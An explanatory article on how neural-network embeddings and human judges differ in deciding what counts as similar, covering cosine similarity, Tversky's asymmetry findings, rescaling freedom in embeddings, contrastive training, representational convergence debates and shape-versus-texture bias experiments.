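# How neural networks and people differ in judging what is the same

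## How similarity is measured in people and in neural networks

A neural network that handles photographs or sentences turns each one into a long list of numbers, a vector called its *embedding*. Training tends to place the embeddings of inputs that the network should handle alike near one another, and engineers use that nearness to measure similarity. Search engines, recommendation systems and filters for duplicate or banned material depend on this measure. People often draw the line between "same" and "different" somewhere else. This difference matters for AI safety because several safety methods assume that people would count items with nearby embeddings as the same.

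*Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with photographs of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A vision model with one fixed embedding per photograph placed the canoe and the cart closest together (both are vehicles). A person who saw the three photographs alongside one of a deer инstead paired the dog with the cart, since both photographs show animals.

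The person's choice was partly inferred. Participants saw nine photographs in a grid and picked the two most like the one in the centre, here the deer. Born and colleagues inferred that the two chosen photographs also resemble each other more than either resembles an unchosen one, though they acknowledge that the original task did not require this.

### Scores and decisions

The usual way to compare two embeddings is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between them:

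cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. The bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths, and dividing by it means only their directions affect the score. A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and -1 means they point in opposite directions. For the vectors (1, 1) and (0, 1), the score is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

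Similarity of this kind has degrees, but whether two items are the same for a purpose is a yes-or-no decision that depends partly on the purpose. Two crops of one photograph are the same to someone clearing out a full hard drive, but different to a lawyer who needs to know which version a newspaper printed. A system turns the score into a decision using a *similarity threshold*, a score above which it treats two items as the same. The result can be a *false match*, a pair that the system treats as the same but people treat as different, or a *missed match*, which is the reverse. Raising the threshold removes false matches and usually adds missed ones.

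### Similar in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in 1972 that "similar" has no definite meaning until someone specifies in what respect. In his example of airport luggage, a spectator notices shape, size and colour, the pilot cares about weight, and the passenger cares about destination and ownership, so which bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner give the underlying argument in *Respects for Similarity*. Any two things share an arbitrary number of properties and differ in an arbitrary number of others, so counting shared properties cannot establish how similar they are unless something restricts which properties count.

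A small calculation shows how much this leaves undecided. Each object is scored 1 or 0 on two features, animal and grey, so an elephant is (1, 1), a rock is (0, 1) and a brown bear is (1, 0). The distance between two objects is the sum of their squared differences on each feature, with each squared difference multiplied by that feature's weight.

| Pair | Animal weighs 4, grey weighs 1 | Animal weighs 1, grey weighs 4 |
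|---|---|---|
| Elephant and rock | 4 | 1 |
| Elephant and bear | 1 | 4 |
| Rock and bear | 5 | 5 |

A judge with the first set of weights rates the elephant and the bear as most similar and picks the rock as the odd one out, while a judge with the second set picks the bear. Both use the same features and values and calculate correctly, so their choices differ only because of the weights.

If the first judge is a person and the second is a network, and both count a distance of 2 or less as "same", the network produces a false match (elephant and rock) and a missed match (elephant and bear). Changing the cutoff can correct a system that is too strict or too lax, but not one that puts the pairs in the wrong order, as this network does. A cutoff of 4 accepts the bear but still accepts the rock, and a cutoff below 1 rejects the rock but also every other pair.

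Even with unequal weights, similarity is still modeled as a distance, which is the same in both directions. Cosine similarity is also the same in both directions. The psychologist Amos Tversky doubted that similarity behaves like a distance. In *Features of Similarity* (1977), he asked 69 students which of two phrases they preferred, and 66 chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" over the reverse. Because this preference might be only a habit of speech, he also had two groups of 77 students rate the similarity of 21 pairs of countries, with the order within each pair reversed between the groups. Ratings were higher on average when the less prominent country came first.

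The asymmetry also appeared in outright judgments of sameness. In another experiment, 32 people saw two block letters flash up one after the other and reported whether they were identical. They wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time when the letter they were checking was part of the reference letter, as F is part of E, and 12.4% of the time when the roles were swapped.

Tversky's explanation treats each object as a set of features:

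S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

Here A and B are the features of the two objects, and f measures how salient a set of features is. Shared features raise similarity, and features that only one object has lower it. Someone who asks how similar *a* is to *b* attends mainly to *a*, which makes α larger than β. China had more salient features of its own than North Korea, so putting China first lowered the score more.

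Tversky also claimed that which things seem alike depends on the other items shown, but the evidence for this is weaker. When he asked students which of Sweden, Poland and Hungary was most similar to Austria, 49% chose Sweden and 36% Hungary. With Norway in place of Poland, 14% chose Sweden and 60% Hungary. In *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, Evers and Lakens (2014) ran preregistered replications of his studies and found an average effect of 4.75%. They also examined a simpler explanation, that Norway splits the votes of people who think Austria resembles a Nordic country. Tversky's figures partly fit this, since Sweden and Norway together drew 40%, not far below the 49% Sweden drew without Norway. Once Evers and Lakens ruled out vote-splitting, they found no sign of a remaining effect in their pooled data.

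Context has a clearer effect when the question itself changes. Medin and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged a snake and a raccoon much more alike in the context of pets than with no context given. Asking about difference instead of similarity also affects judgments. In one of Tversky's comparisons, 67% of the students asked which pair of countries was more similar chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal, but 70% of another group, asked which pair was more different, also chose the Germanys. The students knew more shared and distinctive features of the Germanys, and they seem to have given the shared ones more weight when the question was about similarity.

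Robert Nosofsky, also a psychologist, showed in 1986 that a geometric model could account for much of this if its weights could change with the task. He measured distance as in the elephant example, with each dimension weighted by how much attention it gets. In a follow-up, *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*, he worked out positions for 16 stimuli from the errors people made in identifying them. He then used those positions to predict how people would sort the same stimuli in four categorisation tasks. The predictions were accurate, and an important reason was that he let attention alter the similarities from one task to the next.

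The points can therefore stay fixed while the weights change. This accounts for context better than for asymmetry, since under any one set of weights the distance from *a* to *b* equals the distance from *b* to *a*. The stimuli were also convenient, because they were built from dimensions that people can attend to separately. Photographs have no agreed list of dimensions, and the embeddings that Born and colleagues used have 768 numbers each, most of which may not correspond to anything a person would name. Plain cosine similarity has no term for context, although rescaling the dimensions changes its value.

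### Tasks that people and models can both do

The oldest method is to ask people to rate the similarity of each pair of items on a scale. Tversky's scale ran from 1 for no similarity to 20 for maximal similarity. Researchers then check whether a model's cosine similarities rise and fall with the ratings. Of the common methods, only ratings give every pair a degree of similarity, but a pair's rating depends on which other pairs are in the list. Tversky had students rate pairs of neighbouring countries, such as Italy and Switzerland. The average rating was higher in lists that mixed European and American pairs than in lists confined to one continent, presumably because "European" distinguishes countries only when the list includes some that aren't European. Li, Groos and Bent (2026) add in *Aligned Machine* that rating scales are coarse and that different raters use them inconsistently.

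An *odd-one-out task* does not need a rating scale. A person sees three items and picks the one least like the other two. For a model, researchers compute the three pairwise similarities and count the item outside the closest pair as its choice. Guessing succeeds a third of the time. The third item provides a context for comparing the other two, which helps researchers find out which features people use by default, but the respect in which items are compared can change from one triplet to the next. Each answer also identifies only the closest pair, not the order of the other two. The nine-photograph grid is an efficient way to collect such data because a person picks two of eight photographs, and each of the six left over forms a triplet with the chosen two.

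Li and colleagues instead showed people two pairs at once and asked which pair was more similar. Their 115 participants each made 25 choices about words, images or a mixture. The model's choice is the pair with the higher cosine similarity, and guessing is right half the time. This method can compare pairs that have no item in common, which an odd-one-out task cannot do directly. It also forces a choice even when neither pair may be more similar. Li and colleagues formed their pairs by shuffling a vocabulary at random, so many of the questions probably compared two unrelated pairs.

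Researchers can also build one table of the similarity between every pair of items for people and another for the model, then correlate the two. This correlation is a common measure of *representational alignment*, the degree to which two systems order the same items by similarity in the same way. It reflects the overall layout but can hide errors in the details. For example, 50 animals and 50 vehicles make 4,950 pairs, of which 2,500 join an animal to a vehicle. A model that separated the two groups but ordered everything within them at random would still get a positive correlation. Its errors would include the most similar pairs, where the threshold for judging two items the same usually falls.

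Triplets, pairs of pairs and rank correlations of similarity tables test only the order of similarities, so a model could score perfectly on them and still have its threshold for "same" in the wrong place. Finding people's threshold requires asking them whether two items are the same, and for what purpose. Laboratory same-or-different tasks come close to this, but when letters are flashed for a millisecond, the tasks measure which letters people confuse. These may differ from the letters people would accept as equivalent given time to look.

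### The human ceiling

People also disagree with one another, so no model can match every answer. The *human ceiling* is the highest agreement with people that any model could reach, given that disagreement. Suppose a large group answers four odd-one-out questions, and the three options in each draw these shares:

- 100%, 0% and 0%
- 80%, 20% and 0%
- 60%, 30% and 10%
- 40%, 30% and 30%

A model that gives one answer per question does best by always giving the most popular one. Over the four questions, it then matches 100%, 80%, 60% and 40% of people, so the highest possible average is 70%. A score of 63% is rather good against that maximum, though it would look mediocre against 100%. It is also slightly better than a person would do, since two people drawn at random agree 62% of the time on average. For each question, the chance that they agree is the sum of the squared shares of people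 giving each answer.

Born and colleagues estimate their ceiling as the average share of people who gave the most common answer. They had only one answer to each trial, so they pooled trials whose photographs showed the same classes of object. Pooling can lower the estimate, because people may answer differently when they see different photographs of dogs, which then counts as disagreement between people. Having few answers per question raises the estimate. If two people choose between two options by tossing coins, they agree half the time. The share giving the most common answer is 100% when they agree and 50% when they don't, so it averages 75%, although the true ceiling is 50%.

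In the data that Li and colleagues collected, 161 comparisons had exactly two answers. The two people agreed on 52.8% of these, when random answers would agree on about 50%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.056. For comparisons with three answers, a related measure was 0.077. Of the 399 comparisons with more than one answer, 75.7% had a majority, including the 28.8% that were unanimous, and 24.3% were tied. Li and colleagues emphasise the 75.7% figure, but an odd number of answers to a two-way question always produces a majority.

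The 75 comparisons with eleven or more answers are a better guide. None was unanimous, and the spread Li and colleagues report for them implies that the more popular option drew, on average, no more than about 72% of the answers. A model scored against individual answers to those questions could therefore reach about 72% at best. The same model could score 100% against the majority's choice wherever there was no tie, so a percentage of agreement means little unless we know which of the two it was scored against.

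## Theory: why training does not settle what counts as similar

Most networks are not trained on human similarity judgments. They learn to predict something else, such as which films a customer will watch, and the cosine similarities between their embeddings are a by-product. For some simple models, two versions can make identical predictions but have completely different cosine similarities.

### Same predictions, different cosines

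*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) gives the proof for matrix factorisation, a common method in recommender systems. Each user and each item has a vector, and the model predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors, which is the numerator of the cosine formula.

Suppose two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their cosine similarity is 0. For a user with the vector (a, b), the model predicts scores of a + b and a − b. Now multiply the first coordinate of every film by 10 and divide the first coordinate of every user by 10. The films become (10, 1) and (10, −1), the user becomes (a/10, b), and the predicted scores are still a + b and a − b. But the films' cosine similarity has changed:

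(10 × 10 − 1 × 1) / (√101 × √101) = 99/101 ≈ 0.98

Dividing the films' first coordinate by 10 instead gives a similarity of −0.98. In general, multiplying it by c gives (c² − 1)/(c² + 1), which can be any number between −1 and 1. With a similarity threshold of 0.9, the films count as the same in one version and different in another, although every user gets the same recommendations from both. More viewing data would not help choose between the versions, because they fit any data equally well.

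Larger models have the same problem. Steck and colleagues show that when a model has as many coordinates as items, one permitted rescaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly 0, so each item is similar only to itself. In their simulation of 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items from five clusters, three fairly ordinary rescalings of one trained model produced very different patterns of similarity between the items.

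Whether the user and item matrices can be rescaled freely depends on the model's regularisation, a penalty that engineers add during training to discourage overfitting. If the penalty applies to the product of the two matrices, it depends only on the predictions, so rescaling does not change it. If it applies to each matrix separately, as weight decay does in deep learning, rescaling changes the penalty, and only one set of cosines minimises it.

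That set may still not measure similarity well. Suppose the same two films have two users with the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). Adding up the squares of all the entries gives a penalty of 2c² + 2/c² + 4, which is smallest at c = 1, where the films' cosine is 0. If the users are (4, 1) and (4, −1), the penalty is smallest at c = 2, where the cosine is 0.6, so the films became more similar because the users changed. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the unique answer is the best one.

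Another remedy is to train on cosine similarity directly, which Steck and colleagues also suggest. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) argues that the fault lies in training on dot products and then measuring angles, and proposes keeping every item vector at length 1 throughout training. Setting their lengths to 1 only after training does not help, because an arbitrary rescaling may already have changed the vectors' directions.

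Bouhsine slightly overstates the result in claiming to prove that training at unit length always removes this freedom. At length 1, the two films are about (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Multiplying their first coordinates by √1.8 and their second by √0.2 gives (0.95, 0.32) and (0.95, −0.32). Both still have length 1, and the users' vectors can offset the change as before, but the cosine has gone from 0 to 0.8. A third film at (1, 0) would rule this out, because the rescaling would change its length. Training at unit length can therefore remove the freedom if the items are varied enough, as they probably are in a real catalogue.

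The result covers linear models. Steck and colleagues expect similar or worse problems in deep networks, where each layer may have its own regularisation, but they do not prove this. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) argues more generally that an invertible linear transformation keeps all the information in an embedding but can change the cosines between its vectors. Many current embedding models, including CLIP, which learns from images and their captions, avoid the problem by training on cosine similarities. Because the cosines directly affect the loss in these models, they depend heavily on which pairs the designers chose to bring together.

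### How the choice of pairs defines sameness

*Contrastive training* teaches a network to give some pairs of inputs nearby embeddings and to keep other pairs apart. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, describe a widely used version for images, SimCLR, which needs no labels. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The program takes a batch of photographs, 4,096 by default, and makes two randomly altered copies of each by cropping, changing the colours and blurring.
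2. The network turns each copy into an embedding, and a small extra network, the *projection head*, turns that into a shorter vector, z.
3. The program computes a loss, which is low when the two copies of a photograph are closer to each other than to the other copies in the batch.
4. It adjusts both networks to lower the loss.

For copies i and j of the same photograph, the loss is

ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ]

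where sim is cosine similarity and the sum runs over every copy in the batch except i itself. The *temperature* τ controls how much the closest rivals count, and a low value makes them count more. Suppose τ is 0.1 and there is only one rival. If the matching copy has a cosine of 0.9 and the rival 0.5, the loss is about 0.02. If they swap places, it is about 4.02.

The two copies are a *positive pair*. The loss treats every other pair as different, even two photographs of the same dog, so "same" here means "made from the same photograph by one of these alterations". People may have good reasons for choosing the alterations, but the network is trained only on the resulting pairs.

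For example, if the program only crops, two crops of a photograph usually have similar colours. Chen and colleagues found that colour histograms alone were enough to tell images apart, so the network can solve much of the task by matching colours, which makes colour a shortcut feature. If the program also changes the colours at random, a red car and a yellow-tinted copy of it become a positive pair, and the network can lower its loss by ignoring colour. The first network would be better for finding a red car, but the second is probably better for recognising cars in general. When Chen and colleagues raised the strength of the colour changes from one eighth to full, accuracy at recognising objects rose from 59.6% to 63.2%.

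Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, give a theoretical account of this. They call whatever the alterations never change "content" and whatever they can change "style". Under certain assumptions, they prove that an ideal contrastive learner recovers all the content and that its embedding depends on nothing else. The choice of alterations therefore decides which properties are content. They also trained networks on computer-generated scenes and tried to recover each property of a scene from its embedding. A score of 1 means perfect recovery:

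| Alterations in training | Object's hue | Background's hue | Object's position | Object's class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour changes | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Large crops | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| Small crops | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Small crops and colour changes | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.69 | 1.00 |

Networks trained with large crops kept the object's hue, and those trained with colour changes mostly lost it, as the theory predicts. None of the alterations changes the object's class, yet the class was hard to recover unless the training combined crops with colour changes. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suspect that the networks used shortcuts. Networks trained with small crops also lost the object's hue, perhaps because many of the crops missed the object. Designers can therefore change what a network ignores without knowing exactly which properties are affected.

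A network's earlier layers may also keep information that its final layer discards. Chen and colleagues added rotation to the alterations, then tried to predict how far each image had been turned. They were right 67.6% of the time using the embedding before the projection head, but only 25.6% of the time using the one after it, when guessing would give 25%. Two engineers can therefore get different similarities from the same trained network by using different layers.

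Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, tried to avoid choosing a single set of alterations to ignore. Their network has several embedding spaces, each sensitive to one alteration, such as colour or rotation, and ignoring the rest. When they added rotation to the alterations an ordinary contrastive method learns to ignore, its accuracy at telling which way up an image was fell from 61.1% to 43.3%, while their method scored 65.2% with rotation included. The separate spaces work similarly to Nosofsky's attention weights, because later tasks can use whichever spaces are relevant, but someone still has to decide which alterations get their own space.

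The alterations only partly explain what these networks learn. *Feature Dropout* (2022) points out that engineers could make a network ignore hue by converting every image to greyscale, yet they commonly use random hue changes instead. Many of the later tasks, such as identifying birds, also need colour. Such alterations must therefore help in some way besides teaching the network to ignore things. Designers can also choose positive pairs without altering anything, by pairing images with captions or by pairing examples that share a label, including a label for harmful content.

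### The case for agreement

The argument so far suggests that networks trained in different ways should disagree about similarity, but there is a serious case that they come to agree. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and networks trained on either should come to represent the world that produced both.

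Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect different networks to learn similar representations. Training on more tasks leaves fewer representations that work for all of them. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best solution, if there is one. And deep networks tend to find simple solutions, which makes them more likely to find the same one among the many that fit the data.

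They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world made up of separate events. A contrastive learner treats observations that occur close together in time as positive pairs. With enough data, the dot product of two embeddings approaches, up to a constant, the *pointwise mutual information* of the two observations:

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

This is positive when *a* and *b* occur together more often than they would by chance. If each event produces exactly one image and one sentence, and no two events share either, the probabilities are the same for images as for sentences. A vision model and a language model would then learn the same similarities without training on each other's data.

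Those similarities might still differ from the ones people have in mind. Suppose a dog and a leash each have probability 0.1 and occur together with probability 0.05. Their PMI is log 5, or about 1.6. If a wolf has probability 0.01 and occurs with a dog with probability 0.0001, the PMI of the wolf and the dog is about −2.3. The learner would give the dog and the leash the larger dot product, but most people would probably say that a dog is more like a wolf. Co-occurrence does sometimes produce similarities that match people's. Huh and colleagues derived one arrangement of colours from how often they occur together in images, and another from language models. Both roughly matched a standard map of how people perceive colour.

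The natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, explicitly covers people as well as neural networks. It holds that noise drowns out the effects of most details of a physical system, so only a short summary of them is detectable far away. For example, a gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but someone across the room can predict most of what matters about it from its temperature, pressure and volume. Wentworth expects many kinds of learner to find the same summaries, because these carry almost all the information that is useful at a distance. He thinks everyday human concepts such as "tree" are largely summaries of this kind, so a capable network should learn them too.

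If he is right, networks and people will share many categories. But even if they share the category "car", whether two cars count as the same depends on who is comparing them, as with Goodman's luggage.

### How far models agree with one another

To test their hypothesis, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image-caption pair, they found the ten nearest images according to a vision model and the ten nearest captions according to a language model, then counted how many pairs appeared in both lists. Better language models overlapped more with vision models, but the highest average overlap was only 0.16 out of 1, with chance at about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or real disagreement. They also acknowledge that their proof assumes that images and text carry the same information. *The Representational Alignment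 Hypothesis* (2026) singles out the same assumption. Text can express ideas that are hard to photograph, such as a belief in free speech.

Part of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that some similarity measures give higher scores to networks with longer embeddings even when the networks have nothing in common. Deeper networks also have more layers to compare, so the best match among them is higher by chance. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that images no longer went with their captions, and measured how far the real scores exceeded the shuffled ones. The correction reduced the correlation between the language models' capability and one common measure of overall layout from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for nearest-neighbour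 overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are converging on which items are neighbours, but that there is little evidence that they are converging on the distances between items.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even the neighbours are very close. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1%, and in such a small collection they may be only loosely related. When Koepke and colleagues searched 15 million items instead, the overlap between the ten nearest neighbours in vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The vision model might find another car in the same pose, while the language model found a caption about the same make of car. The overlap stayed stable when they compared the nearest 1% at every collection size.

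In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply that both critiques depend on the choice of measure. An item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger collection, so comparing them tests finer distinctions. They attribute at least part of the fall to this. They also found that Gröger and colleagues' correction can remove a trend when researchers pick the best match across layers. When they compared fixed layers, the trend in overall layout kept its direction, so they consider global convergence an open question.

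This reply does not undo the finding about close neighbours. Koepke and colleagues ran the same test on pairs of vision models and pairs of language models. In the larger collections, the overlap within these pairs stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. Two models of the same kind can therefore agree on fine distinctions, but a vision model and a language model mostly don't. Longer captions improved their agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words. A similarity threshold usually depends on fine distinctions.

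*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence that models converge overwhelming but finds no consensus on what they are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the agreement between models may reflect spurious correlations, and that agreement alone does not show that they have found a single underlying reality.

### Agreement with people is a separate question

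Two models can agree because they share a mistake, or because their designers made the same choices. If every laboratory trains its vision models on similar photographs with the same random colour changes, the models may all treat a red car and a yellow one as nearly the same. Their similarity tables could correlate at 0.95 with one another and at 0 with people's. Koepke and colleagues found a similar split between real models. Language models agreed closely with one another about the order of similarities within a category, at 0.94 to 0.98, but ordered the items differently from vision models, and people could differ from both.

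Huh and colleagues offer some reasons to expect agreement with people. Brains and networks face similar tasks, and earlier experiments found that networks' similarities partly match human perception even when nobody trained them to. But Huh and colleagues also suggest that researchers may be steering AI towards human-like representations, in which case some of the agreement would come from the researchers' goals rather than the world. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) treats the link to brains as a hypothesis. If brains share the representation that models are approaching, the factors that bring models closer together, such as size and skill, should also bring them closer to brain activity.

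Theory can show that a mismatch with people is possible and, in some cases, which choice produces it. The size of the mismatch in a trained network has to be measured, because it depends on the data, the training and which people are judging.

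## Experiments that set shape against texture

A network could recognize an elephant in an ordinary photograph by its outline or its skin, so a correct label does not show which it used. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated the two with *cue-conflict images*, which combine the shape of one object class with the texture of another. Their best-known example is a cat with elephant skin. People still see a cat, but a standard network gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%.

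That network, ResNet-50, is a *convolutional neural network* (CNN), a design that slides small filters across an image and combines their outputs over many layers. Earlier work had found that CNNs could still classify images with their overall shape scrambled, and that they did badly on sketches, which have outlines but almost no texture. These findings didn't fit the common assumption among researchers that the early layers of a CNN detect edges, later ones detect parts such as wheels, and the last ones detect whole objects.

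### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos and colleagues collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten from each of 16 categories such as cat, car and clock. They also collected 48 images of textures, three per category. For animals, the texture was usually a patch of skin or fur. A bottle has no such texture, so they used photographs of many bottles side by side. They planned to test four CNNs and kept only images that all four classified correctly.

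They then combined the two sets by *style transfer*, which uses a neural network to generate an image with the layout of one picture and the local patterns of another. They made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, for a total of 1,280. The two categories were the same in 80 of these, which left 1,200 images in which shape and texture conflicted.

Ten people took the main test. Each image appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by visual noise meant to cut short further processing in the brain. The participants then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. They were asked which object they saw, with no mention of shape or texture. The networks classified the same images. They had been trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, so Geirhos and colleagues mapped those classes onto the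 16 categories.

The score is the *shape bias*:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

The shape bias calculation excludes answers that match neither the shape nor the texture category. If a network classifies 30 images by shape, 90 by texture and 80 as something else, its shape bias is 30/120, or 25%.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. In terms of the earlier example of the elephant, the rock and the bear, people and networks seemed to use the same features but weight them very differently.

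Geirhos and colleagues also ran control experiments. When they told ten other people to ignore texture, the results barely changed, which suggests that people use shape by default. Another ten people, told to ignore shape and report the texture, still often named the shape. In a third control, they cut textures to the outline of an object and left the background white. The networks' texture bias was weaker on these images. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged that many of the style-transfer images were hard for both people and networks to recognise.

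### The effect of training

The texture bias might have come from the design of CNNs or from the way people train them. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether the design was responsible by training networks on the cue-conflict images, with either the shape or the texture as the correct label. They repeated this with large letters made up of small copies of another letter, where "shape" and "texture" differ only in scale. The networks learned to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture, so their design did not prevent them from learning to use shape.

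Hermann and colleagues then looked at how engineers alter photographs during training. A standard step cuts out a random part of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges it. A small crop of a cat may contain plenty of fur but little of the outline, so texture becomes the more reliable clue. When Hermann and colleagues always cropped the centre instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. They raised it further by adding other alterations one after another:

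| Training of ResNet-50 | Named the shape | Named the texture | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with random crops | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| With colour changes, blur and noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Also with crops of at least 64% of the image | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Also with more frequent alterations and three times as much training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

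The standard network named neither the shape nor the texture on about 40% of the images, so its shape bias describes only the other 60%. The last network named the shape more than three times as often as the first. Its higher shape bias therefore reflects better use of shape as well as less use of texture. However, it was 5.5 points less accurate on ordinary photographs.

Chen and colleagues found that contrastive training depends in the same way on how the images are altered. Hermann and colleagues found that the training objective and the network's design had smaller effects than these alterations. They concluded that people and CNNs may seem to differ mainly because they learn from different data. Geirhos and colleagues also found evidence for this. When they trained ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet repainted in the styles of random paintings, its shape bias rose to 81%.

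Hermann and colleagues also recovered more information about shape from the networks' later layers than the networks' answers reflected. A network can therefore label the cat "elephant" while its embedding still contains information about the cat's outline. The cue-conflict test measures labels, and cosine similarities between the same network's embeddings may not match those labels exactly.

### Newer models

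Later models follow shape more often. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) gave the cue-conflict images to vision-language models, which connect a vision network to a language model to answer questions about pictures. When the models had to choose among the 16 categories, their shape bias ranged from about 53% to 74%. CLIP, whose vision network is used in many of these models, scored about 60% by itself.

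The wording of the question also affected shape bias. Gavrikov and colleagues searched for effective prompts and moved one model's shape bias as low as 49% and as high as 72%, with little effect on its accuracy. The vision network's output must therefore contain both cues, and the language model helps determine which one decides the answer. People can also change their answers on request, but only partly. Participants whom Geirhos and colleagues told to report the texture still had a shape bias of about 70%.

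*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) compared a wider set of models with people of different ages. Children aged four to six already had a shape bias of about 88%. None of the existing models tested reached the human range, but a network the researchers trained on images that imitated how human sight develops did.

Two papers from 2026 suggest that whether a model follows shape or texture still depends on the kind of model. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* reports that standard vision networks mostly followed texture on a small cue-conflict set, while networks trained with guidance from language relied more on shape. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* finds that models trained to generate images favour shape much more than traditional CNNs do. It also finds large differences between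 object categories, which an average hides. The vision-language models in these comparisons date from about 2023 to 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

### Removing one cue at a time

All of these comparisons take for granted that the cue-conflict test measures what its name suggests. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute this and identify three faults in its design:

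1. The "texture" in the images is not only texture. Style transfer also carries over colour and small pieces of shape, such as parts of a chair's outline. A network that follows these pieces gets counted as following texture.
2. Style transfer spreads the texture over the whole image, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. CNNs add up local evidence from every position, so the texture class starts with an advantage.
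3. People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of the objects. This may have encouraged them to match outlines, especially when they were unsure.

Burgert and colleagues also object to inferring which cues a network depends on from the cue it follows when two conflict. A network might follow the more conspicuous cue but do nearly as well without it. They therefore removed one cue at a time from ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained.

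The researchers used 800 photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories. To remove the overall shape, they cut each photograph into a grid of nine tiles and shuffled them. To remove local shape as well, they used 36 tiles, each about 37 pixels wide. To reduce texture, they applied a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and to remove colour, they converted the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any photograph. Participants chose from an alphabetical list of category names instead of icons and could also answer "not clear".

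The results are shares of the accuracy that each observer had on the original photographs:

| Observer | Overall shape removed | Local shape removed | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXt V2, a newer CNN | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
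| EfficientNet, a CNN | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept only 28% of its accuracy when the tiles were shuffled, compared with 80% when the filter reduced the texture. Shuffling preserves the texture within each tile, so a network that classified mainly by texture should have lost little accuracy. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mostly on local shape, meaning small contours and parts of objects. They also found that newer training methods made ResNet-50 much less dependent on local shape, although some newer CNNs, such as EfficientNet, depended on it as much as the standard ResNet-50 did.

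The two alterations were not equally severe, which weakens the comparison between 28% and 80%. Burgert and colleagues measured very similar alterations and found that the filter left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling 36 tiles left about 18% of the shape. The network might have lost more accuracy if the filter had removed more texture. Shuffling also creates false edges where the tiles meet, and some newer training methods mask or mix parts of images, which may have prepared the newer networks for shuffled images. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their alterations leave traces of the cues they are meant to remove and add artefacts, and that training may have resembled the test.

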